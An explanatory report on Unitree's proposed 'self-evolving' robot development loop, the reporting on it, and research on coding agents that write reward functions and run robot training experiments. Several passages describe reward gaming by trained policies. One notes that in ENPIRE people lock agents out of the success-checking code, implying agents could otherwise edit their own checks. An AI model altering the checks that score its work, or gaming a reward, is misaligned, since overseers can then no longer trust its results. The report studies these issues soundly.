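# Unitree's "self-evolving" system for improving humanoid robots

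## How a humanoid robot learns a skill today

Unitree Robotics is a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots. In August 2026 its founder, Wang Xingxing, described a system in which AI models would do much of the work of developing those robots. The models would search research papers, write control code, train it in simulation, test it on physical machines, and use the scores to guide the next attempt. Wang calls this self-evolution, and the repeating cycle is the self-evolution loop. Engineers now do most of this work themselves, and their methods depend on whether the robot has to move its own body or handle an object.

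Wang founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, and the company sold robot dogs before it built humanoids. Its flagship humanoid is the G1, and it sells a larger model, the H2, to research institutions and other buyers. Unitree delivered more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market, according to Campbell's *The Robots Cometh* (2026). On 19 August 2026 it became the first humanoid maker to list on mainland China's stock market, in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Unitree is known mainly for how its robots move. They dance and do backflips on television, and the day before the listing TechNode reported the company's latest athletic claims in *Unitree says its new humanoid reaches 12.66 m/s and jumps 2 meters* (2026). Useful work is a small part of the business. In the first nine months of 2025, research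 and education brought in 73.6% of humanoid revenue, shows and displays 17.4%, and industry 9%, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Use Case Challenge Confronts China’s Humanoid Robot Industry*.

### Movement: a score and a simulator

A learned skill is a policy, a trained program that turns what a robot senses into motor commands. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical body controller in *Teleopit*. Fifty times a second, it reads the joint angles and speeds, the robot's rate of turn, the direction of gravity and the movement it should follow, then outputs a target angle for each of the robot's 29 joints. A simpler controller drives the motors towards those angles 200 times a second.

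Engineers train such a policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rather than writing its rules by hand. The robot acts, a formula scores the result, and behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. People write this formula, called the reward function, and for walking it often has more than 20 terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) describes a G1 that learned to walk with fewer than ten. The robot gains points for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, lifting its feet to a set height and staying up. It loses points for straying far from a default pose, crossing its feet, tilting its torso or changing its commands abruptly.

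Each reward term has a formula and a weight. Wu and colleagues score most of their terms as exp(−e/σ²), where e is the squared error and σ sets how quickly the score falls as the error grows. For torso position, σ is 0.3 metres, so a robot exactly on target scores 1, a robot 30 centimetres off scores 0.37, and a robot 60 centimetres off scores about 0.02. This term has a weight of 0.5, while staying in the episode without failing has a weight of 3 and forcing a joint past its limit has a weight of −10. Training then searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the current reward and γ is a number just under 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Seo and colleagues found that a γ of 0.97 suited walking and 0.99 suited copying longer human movements such as a dance. These values correspond to looking roughly 33 and 100 steps ahead.

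The trial and error happens in simulation. Seo and colleagues ran thousands of virtual robots at once and gave each a new target speed every ten seconds. A fifth of the time the target was zero, so that the robots also learned to stand. The simulator pushed them at intervals and ended the attempt whenever a torso touched the ground. The G1 learned to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) used Unitree's own training software with 4,096 simulated robots, and training took 30 to 45 minutes. The policy was then checked in a different simulator before being loaded onto a physical G1.

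Because the computing is this quick, human work takes most of the time. People choose the terms and weights, watch the policy on a real robot, work out why it stumbles there, correct the simulator and train again. Seo and colleagues say this cycle repeats until the policy is reliable. Some loss of performance between simulation and hardware is normal, and engineers call it the sim-to-real gap.

### Handling objects: demonstrations to copy

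Developers can score a robot's walking with a few measurements. Tasks such as tidying a table or putting away a bottle are harder to score with a formula, so developers mostly use imitation learning for them, training a policy to copy recorded demonstrations.

The recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. In Wu and colleagues' system, the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and ankle trackers. Software tracks 24 joints of the operator's body, 26 points on each hand and the direction of the head, converts this data into commands for the robot's body, fingers and camera, and sends the robot's view back to the headset. Meanwhile, a recorder stores what the robot senses alongside what the operator commands. *Uni-VLaT* (2026), a project on the G1, saved such a pair 50 times a second, so 56 recordings of table sweeping, 24 minutes in total, contained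 72,301 pairs. In its simplest form, training reduces the average difference between the policy's command and the operator's for the same observation. A single task can require little data. Wu and colleagues trained two policies on 96 successful demonstrations of placing a bottle, and the policies succeeded in 90% and 95% of trials.

The better of the two, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. VLAs build on foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and can use for many tasks. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) notes that VLAs have shown some ability to handle objects and instructions that were not in their training data.

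In Wang's division of the field, the other main school uses world models, which predict what will happen next, often as video, given the robot's actions. Some developers train one network both to predict the coming images and to choose the actions, and call it a world-action model. The version that Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested in *Language-Forcing* predicts video only during training, to improve what the policy learns.

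A humanoid that does chores needs both reinforcement learning and imitation. *HuGe* (2026) describes one common arrangement, in which the VLA sets targets for the arms and sends movement commands to the legs, while a controller trained by reinforcement learning handles walking and posture. Teleoperation relies on the same kind of controller to keep the robot upright as it follows the operator's movements.

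### Carrying a box, from first decision to test

Suppose the skill is to carry a box from one table to another. An engineer first decides what the robot will do and what will count as success, which partly depends on the hardware. The G1 in *HITCH* (2026) had rubber hands without finger control and could hold an object only between its palms, so the team gave it a box about 20 centimetres on each side. Success meant the box stood upright on the other table after both hands had let go. These decisions take an engineer little time compared with the steps that follow.

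The robot then needs a body controller. A team can train one as described above or use a ready-made one. The *Uni-VLaT* recordings ran through SONIC, an existing whole-body controller.

Recording the demonstrations is manual work throughout. Li and colleagues used 200 demonstrations for the instruction "Carry the box" and 200 for each of four other tasks. The recordings in *Uni-VLaT* averaged between 17 and 26 seconds, so 200 recordings of that length would contain about an hour to an hour and a half of robot motion. The session itself must last much longer, because someone has to put the box back every time and repeat failed attempts. Afterwards, someone has to go through the recordings and discard the bad ones.

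Computers do the training, but people choose the settings, and a poor choice lowers performance. Li and colleagues add a term to the training objective, and they compared five weights for it to find the best. In their simulated tests, doubling the best weight cut average success from 79% to 69%, about the rate without the term.

Finally, the policy is tested on the robot while a person watches. Li and colleagues gave each policy 30 attempts, with the box in positions not used in training. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in half of them and the best policy in 73%, well below what the bottle-placing results might suggest. The carrying test in *HITCH* had 20 episodes. Between episodes, the team changed the robot's starting position, the box's position and the angle of the tables, and an operator judged every attempt.

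If the result is poor, engineers look for the cause and return to an earlier stage, often the recording. More demonstrations help. In Li and colleagues' simulated tasks, the model without their extra term succeeded 34% of the time when trained on a tenth of the demonstrations and 68% when trained on all of them.

According to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026), Unitree's system would shift programming, simulation, testing and optimisation from engineers to AI. The article does not list recording demonstrations, which probably takes as many human hours as any other step for a skill like this one.

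### New objects, new rooms, new tasks

The team now has a robot that can carry that box between those tables most of the time. Generalisation means success with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data, and Wang considers the lack of it the industry's biggest bottleneck. He gave his fullest account in a speech at the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, and an edited version appears in 陈 (2026), *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* ("Wang Xingxing's first public speech since the listing"). Wang said that the success rate can come close to 100% in a fixed setting with enough data and training, but that it drops severely if the object or the surroundings change somewhat. Every new task needs another round of training, and even then the robots are less efficient than people. Training settings can be narrow. One Unitree robot, which uses a single model for seven or eight tasks in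 tidying a meeting room, learned mainly from data the company collected in one room. In February, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's Wang Xingxing*, Wang also said that models do well on single repetitive tasks but still lag on jobs with many steps.

Outside tests largely support his view, though the size of the drop in success depends heavily on what changes. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) tested six publicly released models, including Unitree's UnifoLM-VLA-0, on simulated manipulation tasks. Unitree's model succeeded in 97.9% of the standard tasks, but its success rate fell to 79% when the objects were laid out differently and to 57% when the camera was moved. Changed lighting, which *Is Success All You Need?* lists as a weakness of VLAs in general, had little effect here, with success staying near 94%. The team grades its run of Unitree's model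 as a near-reproduction and excludes it from strict comparisons. However, π0.5, a VLA from the American company Physical Intelligence whose run met the full standard, also fell from 96.5% to 71% when the camera was moved.

Wang's explanation is that current models get the broad movement right but fail in the last few centimetres or millimetres, when the hand has almost closed on the object and the robot cannot correct a small remaining error. A language model's input and output are both digital text, so they introduce no physical error, whereas a robot's cameras and motors introduce some at every step. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which disturbed seven VLAs in simulation, supports this. When the robot's actions were delayed, with the object and room unchanged, the models kept on average only 48% of their undisturbed success rate. They kept 78% when a distracting object was added and 33%, the worst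 result, when part of the camera's view was blocked.

Wang proposes that a robot would be generally useful if it could complete about 80% of the tasks people give it in speech or text, in about 80% of unfamiliar places. He expects this to take two or three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from its "ChatGPT moment"* that Wang's longest estimate a year earlier was five years.

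Wang proposes the self-evolution loop as a way to get there sooner, but it addresses the work of retraining more directly than generalisation. If AI models wrote the code, ran the simulations and helped judge the tests, engineers would spend fewer hours on each new task. The resulting policy could still fail when somebody moves the camera. To make such failures less likely, the loop would have to find training methods or data that generalise better than the ones engineers use now.

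## What Unitree has said its system will do

Nearly everything known about the self-evolution loop comes from Wang's remarks at five events between 19 August and 5 November 2026. He has described a procedure and shown a diagram of it. Journalists' accounts of the remarks, in Chinese, English and Russian, differ on how much of the work people would still do and whether Unitree is building a new model or a way of working with existing ones.

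### Five appearances in eleven weeks

Wang first raised the idea at a lunch for guests on 19 August, the day Unitree's shares began trading. 陈 reports that he spoke of the "self-evolution of physical AI robots" (physical AI is AI that acts in the world through a machine). He described a plan in which foundation models would join the steps of development into one closed loop, and the work would gradually depend less on human labour.

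Wang gave a fuller account a day later, in his World Robot Conference speech. He said Unitree had proposed the project only the day before and was still "pre-researching" it (预研, yùyán), which means doing early work on a technology before full development begins. He also said programmers had used AI heavily for several years, while robot developers had used it comparatively little. China Daily quoted him calling the goal "something very worthwhile to pursue", and 高 (2026), in *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, a report for China Science Daily, describes the loop as a concept. DoNews' *王兴兴：机器人的进化速度正在大幅提升，未来可能超出预估* (2026) already refers to the "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1.0" plan, so the "V1.0" in later reports does not mark a finished release.

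On 9 September Wang returned to the subject at a conference on private enterprise. According to China Youth Daily's *宇树科技王兴兴：要完善人形机器人的“自我进化”能力* (2026), he said that humanoids had improved quickly in the past year or two, but companies still relied on people to write the programs. He also expanded on the plan, saying that the tests on physical robots would run in batches and that the system would keep the versions that did well.

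The Hangzhou event on 22 October was Unitree's first conference for partner companies in its ten years. Wang called his speech "Believe, believe in AI as much as possible", according to 邱 (2026) in *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破，非常害怕浪费每一天*, a report for the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The South China Morning Post covered the speech the same day, and most readers outside China learned of the plan through that coverage. Karimov (2026) summarised it for the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta in *Китайские инженеры привьют роботам саморазвитие*, reporting that Wang had called the loop the company's most important initiative of the year. The loop was still at the preliminary stage. In *宇树科技正预研物理AI自进化大模型*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 徐 and 刘 (2026) use the word 预研 ("preliminary research"), as Wang had nine weeks earlier.

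Wang was more cautious on 5 November at the Hongqiao International Economic Forum in Shanghai, where he said that robotics companies, including Unitree, had progressed more slowly on automated self-improvement than the developers of large AI models, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). Systems for large models can already collect and label data, train, generate metrics and optimise themselves with less human involvement. He expected self-improvement in robots to speed up "like a snowball", and said that Unitree could afford to test on 10,000 robots.

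### The loop, step by step

People start the cycle. In 陈's edited transcript of the August speech, Unitree's staff set the rules, pass on their experience, impose constraints and provide tools. Wang gave no examples. For the box-carrying task described earlier, a rule might be that both hands must let go of the box at the end, and a constraint might be a limit on the force at each joint. The tools would have to include a simulator and a way to load a policy onto the robot. DoNews also lists a step for defining the task, but doesn't specify who or what defines it. If Unitree's engineers do, they still make the decisions that come before any code is written, such as what counts as success.

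A coding agent then searches the internet for recent papers, strong research results and good open-source projects, and uses what it finds to write code that controls the robot. A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human help, and Wang wants this one to use the most advanced foundation models available. He said coding agents already do fairly well at programming simple deep reinforcement learning algorithms, in which the policy is a neural network, and invited his audience to try it.

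That remark is the closest thing to evidence in his August speech that the loop can work, and it covers only part of what the loop is meant to do. Unitree's robots are already good at movement, the main use of reinforcement learning, but the skills Wang says are missing, such as tidying an unfamiliar room, depend mostly on imitation learning. An agent that can write a walking program in an afternoon may not be able to get a robot to put away a bottle.

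Next, the system checks the code in simulation and trains the policy there. A physical robot might then run the trained policy, as in current practice, or the code might call on a large model to control the robot, which is how 高 describes the step. The difference matters because a model that can control a robot directly may need no training for the task, which would leave much less to do in simulation. 邱 reports that Unitree has tried direct control with GPT-6 Astra, a foundation model from the American company OpenAI, but Wang has not said how those trials relate to the loop.

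After the physical test, an AI model would do part of the scoring and people could do the rest. Wang explained that people would be involved because human experience is very important and a person can easily tell a good result from a bad one. The scores go back to the coding agent, which begins the next version.

In the procedure Wang described in August, one agent writes a program, receives a score and revises the program. To revise it well, the agent has to work out why the last attempt failed, which is also the hard part for an engineer. In September, he described testing many versions in a batch and keeping the best ones, which is closer to selective breeding. This method can make progress even if nobody understands the failures, but every discarded version requires a test on a physical machine. Wang has not explained how Unitree would combine the two procedures. Since he also wants to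 train humanoids by the thousand, he probably expects a fair share of the improvement to come from selection.

In August, he called the cycle on his slide the simplest possible example and said the real one would be more complicated. He promised faster development only if the whole chain came together as a system and ran.

Wang also gave reasons why the loop should improve with time, and 高 lists three. Better foundation models would make the loop more capable. It could use data more efficiently by combining simulated, real-world and human data. And as Unitree put more robots to work, it would collect more test data and could keep adding skills instead of developing them and throwing them away. The list does not include greater precision, although Wang had just named the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement as the main obstacle, and Quiroz-Gutierrez presents the loop as a way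 to perfect them. The loop might do that, since a faster development cycle would let Unitree try more remedies for the error, but Wang's description contains no particular remedy.

### Four things "self-evolving" could mean

The term could refer to at least four different arrangements. They differ in what changes and in what causes the change.

In Wang's loop, the scores go to the coding agent, and the robot receives a new policy from outside. He has not described a robot that adjusts its own policy while it works, which is what the phrase "self-evolving robot" most naturally suggests. If such a robot dropped a box in the morning, it would change its policy and grip differently in the afternoon, without help from anyone at the company.

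A company could also collect data from all its robots and retrain one policy that they share, so that each robot learns from the others' mistakes. Wang expects something like this, arguing that wider deployment would supply more data. In 邱's account of the October speech, more robots at work likewise produce more real data, which drives further rounds of improvement. But Wang presents this as a benefit that would come once the loop was running and robots were widely used. Unitree has so far held back from large-scale deployment in factories and homes, so most of that data does not exist yet.

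In a third arrangement, AI does the engineers' work. It reads the papers, writes the reward function, starts the training run and decides what to try next, while the robot and its policy may be quite ordinary. This closely matches the published description, and "automated robot development" would be a more accurate name for it. *Unitree Says 'self-evolving Robots' Are Next for Humanoids* (LampLighter, 2026), a post on the forum Drudge Retort, quotes Wang's October remarks in English. In them, he draws a comparison with engineers who "had to write code and debug manually". He expects AI models to take over more of the planning and iteration as they improve.

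Finally, the AI that does the engineering could itself become better at it. This is what people usually mean by self-improving AI, and it would require the loop's results to change the coding agent, for instance by retraining it on its successes and failures. Wang says instead that the loop will get better every month and every year because foundation models do, and that it can follow the progress of AI worldwide. In that case, the AI would improve because Unitree installed better models trained by other companies.

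His other remarks in October also suggest that Unitree will rely on other companies' models. At an industry fair in Shanghai in the middle of the month, he said that OpenAI's next model, GPT-7, might completely solve the current bottlenecks in robotics, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). At the Hangzhou conference, he said that Unitree was working with model companies in China and abroad. Unitree would benefit from every new model without paying to train it, but so would any competitor with access to the same models. A lasting advantage would therefore have to come from the parts that Unitree supplies itself: the rules, tools, robots and test results.

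The loop might achieve a weaker form of self-improvement on its own. If the agent kept a record of what had worked, or a growing library of skills, it would be better equipped for later tasks even if its foundation model stayed the same. Wang's comments about accumulating skills are compatible with this, but he has not said whether the agent would remember anything from one task to the next. Without such a memory, it would start every task with the same abilities.

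The loop is separate from two other systems that Wang presented at the same events. In August he showed a robot that makes up movements in response to speech. The spoken command goes to a remote server, where an AI model generates a movement and the system checks it before sending it to the robot, with a delay of a few seconds. In November he described two robots that fight without human control, using a world model that processes their camera images. Both systems are more concrete than the self-evolution loop, and Unitree has demonstrated the first on stage. But a robot does not learn by generating a new movement, and neither system, as Wang describes them, rewrites its own training code.

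### Where the reports disagree

The most important disagreement is over how much people are still involved. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*, published on 24 October and based on the South China Morning Post's coverage, opens by claiming that the robots will improve "without any input from human engineers". That is wrong, and the same article corrects it further down. In the passage that LampLighter copied to the forum, people still give feedback and assess performance, and full automation is a goal to approach as closely as possible. The opening line also leaves out the people who set the rules and provide the tools.

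TechRadar and others made the system sound more independent than it is, and Wang is partly responsible. In all accounts of the August speech, people take part in the scoring, but accounts from September and October differ on this point.

| Wang's remarks | Account | Who scores the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | 陈 | Partly an AI model, partly people |
| 20 August | 高 | AI and people together |
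| 20 August | China Daily | AI systems and human engineers |
| 20 August | Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI, in collaboration with people |
| 9 September | China Youth Daily | The robots; no mention of people |
| 22 October | 徐 and 刘 | The model itself |
| 22 October | 邱 | An "autonomous evaluation system" |
| 22 October | LampLighter, quoting TechRadar | People still assess performance |

The entry from 徐 and 刘 is based on a direct quotation from Wang, who says that the model scores the test results itself and feeds them back. Their four-part summary of the loop (AI drives it, AI does the research and modelling, AI trains and verifies, AI improves and optimises) gives people no role. Unitree may have decided between August and October to drop human scoring, but Wang was more likely compressing a long description into one sentence, since another account of the same speech gives people a role. Until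 Unitree publishes something more exact, the safest reading is that AI and people would share the scoring and that the company wants people to do less of it.

Some accounts also attribute the coding agent's work to the robots. Karimov writes that the system will let humanoid robots write code and run simulations themselves, and China Youth Daily describes robots gathering papers from leading journals. In the August speech, the coding agent does these jobs and the robot is tested. The agent is software and need not run on a robot. Karimov also reports that Wang presented the project to the public on 22 October, but it was already two months old by then.

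Reports differ on what "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1.0" is. 徐 and 刘 call it a large model, 邱 calls it a model system, and DoNews calls it a plan. A large model is a trained network that other people could, at least in principle, run and compare with its rivals. Wang, however, describes an agent workflow, in which an existing model uses a series of tools to get a job done. In the Xinhua report, he describes the steps, from finding papers to scoring the tests. Unitree does train its own models and may yet train one for this purpose, perhaps to do the scoring, but the descriptions don't imply that it has. Readers of the Xinhua headline could easily conclude that a new Unitree model is on the way.

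In the passage that LampLighter quotes, TechRadar's article also calls the project "Unitree Rehearsal", a name the Chinese reports do not use. It may be a mistranscription or mistranslation of "Unitree is pre-researching", because the word for preliminary research, 预研 (yùyán), differs only in tone from the word for rehearsal, 预演 (yùyǎn). This is a guess, but it is reason enough not to use the name unless Unitree confirms it.

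### What Unitree has not disclosed

Unitree has not named the foundation model that would serve as the coding agent. Wang's description, "the most advanced", could apply to a different model every few months. The trials with GPT-6 Astra show that Unitree has access to that model, but not that the loop uses it. The company also has not identified the simulator, the robots it would run the tests on, or the tasks it would try first.

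Wang has not explained what information the AI model would use to score a test, how its scores would combine with people's scores, or which would take priority if they differed. He has also not said who would put the box back on the table between attempts, or who could stop a robot that was about to damage something.

The reports of his speeches give no success rate for any skill the loop produced, no count of completed cycles and no estimate of the engineering hours saved. They mention no paper or released code. It is unclear whether the loop has completed a full cycle, from a search for papers to a scored test on a physical robot and back to the agent. Some parts may well be working, and Wang's comment about simple reinforcement learning suggests that the code-writing part is. 邱, writing the day after the Hangzhou conference, noted that Unitree had mainly disclosed technical ideas, and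 that the system's training efficiency, ability to transfer skills and real-world success rate had yet to be verified.

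## Having an AI model write the training code

In the first half of Unitree's loop, an AI model writes code and uses it to train a policy in simulation. Published work on this approach goes back to 2023. The coding agent starts with a description of the task, a list of what it can read and control in the simulator, the rules people have set, and the scores of earlier attempts. For carrying a box, the description could be a single sentence, and the list would include the position of the box, the angle and speed of every joint, the force on each hand, and the commands the robot accepts.

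The agent writes ordinary program code. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes programs that control the robot directly from programs that help train a policy, such as reward functions and training settings. Wang's phrase "control code" could cover either. Mistakes in a control program tend to show as soon as the robot runs it, but a badly designed reward function can run without errors for the whole of training and teach the robot to perform the wrong behavior well.

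### A reward that teaches a robot to stand still

Suppose the agent has to get a simulated robot to walk at 1 metre per second, and it writes a reward with two terms:

r = exp(−(v − 1)²/0.25) + 0.5

The robot receives the reward r at every step. The first term depends on the robot's speed v, in metres per second, and reaches its maximum of 1 at the target speed. The 0.5 is a bonus for staying upright. A robot that falls receives no reward for the rest of the episode.

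A robot that stands still has v = 0, so the first term of its reward is exp(−4), or about 0.02. With the 0.5 bonus, it averages 0.52 per step. A robot that walks at exactly the right speed gets 1.5 per step, but if it falls a fifth of the way through, its average over the whole episode is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. The robot therefore learns to stand still. Cutting the bonus to 0.05 makes walking score higher than standing, even with the fall.

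| Behaviour | Average reward with a bonus of 0.5 | Average reward with a bonus of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Walks at 1 m/s, falls a fifth of the way through | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Walks at 1 m/s to the end | 1.50 | 1.05 |

Walking to the end of the episode earns the most under both formulas. With the larger bonus, though, standing earns more than anything else the simulated robots can do early in training, when none of them can walk far. If the bonus is 0.5, a robot would have to walk at the target speed for more than a third of the episode to earn more than it would by standing. For a robot that falls after a fifth of the episode, standing earns more once the bonus exceeds about 0.23.

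A policy that is slowly learning to walk could easily score 0.52 too, so the average reward alone would not reveal the problem. An agent that also receives the separate terms has a good idea of what to edit, because the upright bonus is at its maximum and the speed term is almost zero.

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a real project in which a coding agent trained two kinds of policy for a simulated four-legged robot, on the same terrain and with the same reward. Both kinds usually lasted to the end of the episode, but one walked and the other stood still. The walking kind missed the commanded speed by less than 0.3, and the standing kind missed it by more than 1.4. The reward cannot have been the only cause of the standing, since it worked for the other kind. How well a reward formula works depends partly on the learning method,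 so it is hard to judge a formula without running the training.

### Eureka: write, train, rewrite

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, turned this trial and error into an automatic search. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that show which quantities a reward can use.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another.
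3. The system trains a policy on each of them by reinforcement learning and scores every finished policy with a separate measure of success.
4. The system picks the reward function whose policy scored best and writes a summary of its training, with the value of each reward term and the success score at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward function and the summary, and writes 16 revised versions.

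The system runs five rounds and keeps the best reward function from any of them. Ma and colleagues repeated the whole search five times for each task, producing up to 400 reward functions. Each round generates a batch of 16, so at least one is likely to run even if most crash. If each function had an independent 70% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one in 300 batches.

The search looks for the reward code R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that training produces from R, and F is the measure of success. R has to guide a robot that cannot yet do the task, so it needs terms that reward partial progress. F only has to measure the result, and for many of the tasks it was 1 for success and 0 for failure. People had written F for every task in the study, so a company running the same search on a new skill would have to supply its own F.

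In one published example, GPT-4 wrote the reward for a simulated hand that had to turn an object. Its first version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping away. The revised version replaced this with a term that grows as the fingertips get closer, made the rotation term stricter, and added a term that applies when the object spins too fast.

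Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including walking machines, a flying one and pairs of human-like hands. They compared its rewards with those written by the tasks' own designers. They also tried training on F alone and using L2R, an earlier method in which a language model fills in templates. They report that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one set and 15 of the 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 overall.

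The feedback accounts for a good part of the result. When GPT-4 received only the success score, without the values of the separate reward terms, average performance on the first set fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 attempts also beat a single round of 32, so revising helped more than making additional first attempts.

In one experiment, a person took over the feedback, describing in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward to match. The resulting robot ran a little more slowly than the one from the automatic search, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it. Its gait was steadier, which the success score had not measured. This supports Wang's argument for keeping people involved in the scoring.

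A later paper, *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), has the language model also derive the measure of success from the task description, which would remove the need for a person to write F. It reports that results still vary widely, that the average candidate fails, and that finding a good one takes several runs. In simulation, those runs take only computing time.

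### DrEureka: from the simulator to a Unitree robot

Eureka's policies had been run only in simulation. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried one on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, and the robot covered no distance. A policy can often raise its simulated score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally, and a search based only on that score will favour rewards that allow this.

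DrEureka adds three steps. First, it instructs GPT-4 to include reward terms that keep the robot stable and its movements smooth. Second, once Eureka has produced a reward and a policy, the system changes one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction or motor strength, and records the range in which the policy still succeeds. Third, GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary within those ranges during a second round of training. This technique, called domain randomisation, trains the policy to cope with conditions that differ from the simulator's defaults. GPT-4 writes 16 versions of these settings, and the system trains a policy with each.

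The team ran all 16 policies on the Go1, on a five-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second. The policies averaged 1.66 metres per second, and the best averaged 1.83 and always finished the track. A policy trained with a reward and settings that human researchers designed averaged 1.32 metres per second and covered 4.17 metres. The comparison somewhat favours DrEureka, because the human-designed policy had learned to follow a range of speeds.

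On a robot hand that had to turn a cube for 20 seconds, DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.4 radians, about one and a half full turns, compared with 3.2 radians for the human-designed policy. The average DrEureka policy turned the cube 4.7 radians but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. Choosing the right one of the 16 DrEureka policies was therefore important, but Ma and colleagues couldn't do so in simulation and had to test them all on the hardware. Running 16 tests is manageable with a small robot dog or a hand on a table, but riskier with a humanoid, which has further to fall.

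The team also had the Go1 walk on top of a yoga ball, a task for which no human-designed reward existed. It stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where it was loosely strapped to a person who could catch it, and for more than four minutes outdoors.

DrEureka uses the language model only before the physical robot runs, and does not feed the results back to the model. Unitree's loop would feed them back.

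In *MimicAgent* (2026), coding agents write a rough example of the movement instead of a reward. The example is a short program that specifies where a four-legged robot's body and feet should go, and reinforcement learning then trains a policy to follow it. The paper argues that both people and language models find it much easier to describe a movement than to tune a reward. The rough movements were good enough to train policies that worked on a physical robot. For Unitree, which is known for robots that dance and do backflips, this may be a more natural starting point than Eureka.

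### Agents that run the experiments themselves

In Eureka, the language model writes only the reward, and the rest of the procedure is fixed. A coding agent can also decide which experiment to run, start it, detect that it has stalled and look for the cause. In Khandelwal and Gupta's project, Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, did this for more than 70 training experiments on a simulated four-legged robot crossing rough ground. The experiments came in 14 waves, each based on the results of the one before.

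Much of the agent's work was on problems other than rewards, such as training runs that kept freezing. The agent tried fewer simulated robots, different starting positions and larger memory buffers before it found that the freezes happened on terrain with boxes and stairs. It switched to smoother ground, which made long runs possible, although some still froze in later waves. It also copied four reward terms from publicly available training code for a similar robot, including one for moving diagonal pairs of legs together. Wang's plan includes a larger search of this kind, through papers and open-source projects.

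The first settings for the new terms were too harsh, and every robot fell immediately, probably because the penalties outweighed the gains at every step, so ending the episode quickly gave the highest total reward. The agent softened the penalties, and the next wave produced a policy that missed the commanded speed by 0.29 and completed 97% of its episodes. Four more waves reduced the error to 0.263, and the last two brought no improvement.

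Khandelwal and Gupta also report that the average reward rose about sixteenfold, from between 7 and 10 to 116. This figure means little, because the agent kept changing the formula that produced it. Judging by the speed error, which is a better measure, most of the progress seems to have come from a few early discoveries. People still chose the general topic of each phase, and they told the agent to consult other projects' code. The robot was simulated throughout.

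*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Unitree proposes, because its agents work on physical robots from the start. The team, from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and a coding agent. In the first stage, the agents write the routines that reset the scene and check for success, and people correct them. The team then prevents the agents from changing those routines. In the second stage, the agents work without people. Each reads the research literature, forms a hypothesis, edits the training code, runs the new policy on its arms and studies the recordings. The agents share their code, so each can copy changes that worked at other stations.

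Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks that included sliding a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide and cutting a zip tie. An attempt counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded in about 40% of them would reach 99%. They are not independent, because the robot can react to its last mistake, and the team regards recovery as part of the skill. That is reasonable for tasks the robot can try again, but less so when a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass.

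The block-sliding task was much harder on physical robots than in simulation. In simulation, all three agents the team compared solved it by writing control rules. Codex, running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached 95% within about two hours, and Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took twice as long. On the physical arms, two of the three failed. Friction and the movement of the block varied between trials, so a change that helped once might not help again. For later tasks, the team encouraged the agents to combine written rules with trained policies.

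On pin insertion, one of those tasks, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few accounted for most of the improvement. The largest gain, 10.8 percentage points, came from keeping the policy close to its demonstrations while reinforcement learning adjusted it. This technique was already known, but the agents found in hours that it worked for this task.

Adding robots sped up the work, but not in proportion to their number. Going from one station to eight cut the time for block-sliding from about five hours to two, and for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The arms were idle while the agents read logs and wrote code, and larger teams of agents spent more of their time reading one another's work. The amount of text the models processed grew faster than the number of robots. Unitree has talked of testing on 10,000 robots, and for that it would need a better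 way to divide the work than giving each robot an agent that reads what all the others have done.

### Writing the controller instead of training one

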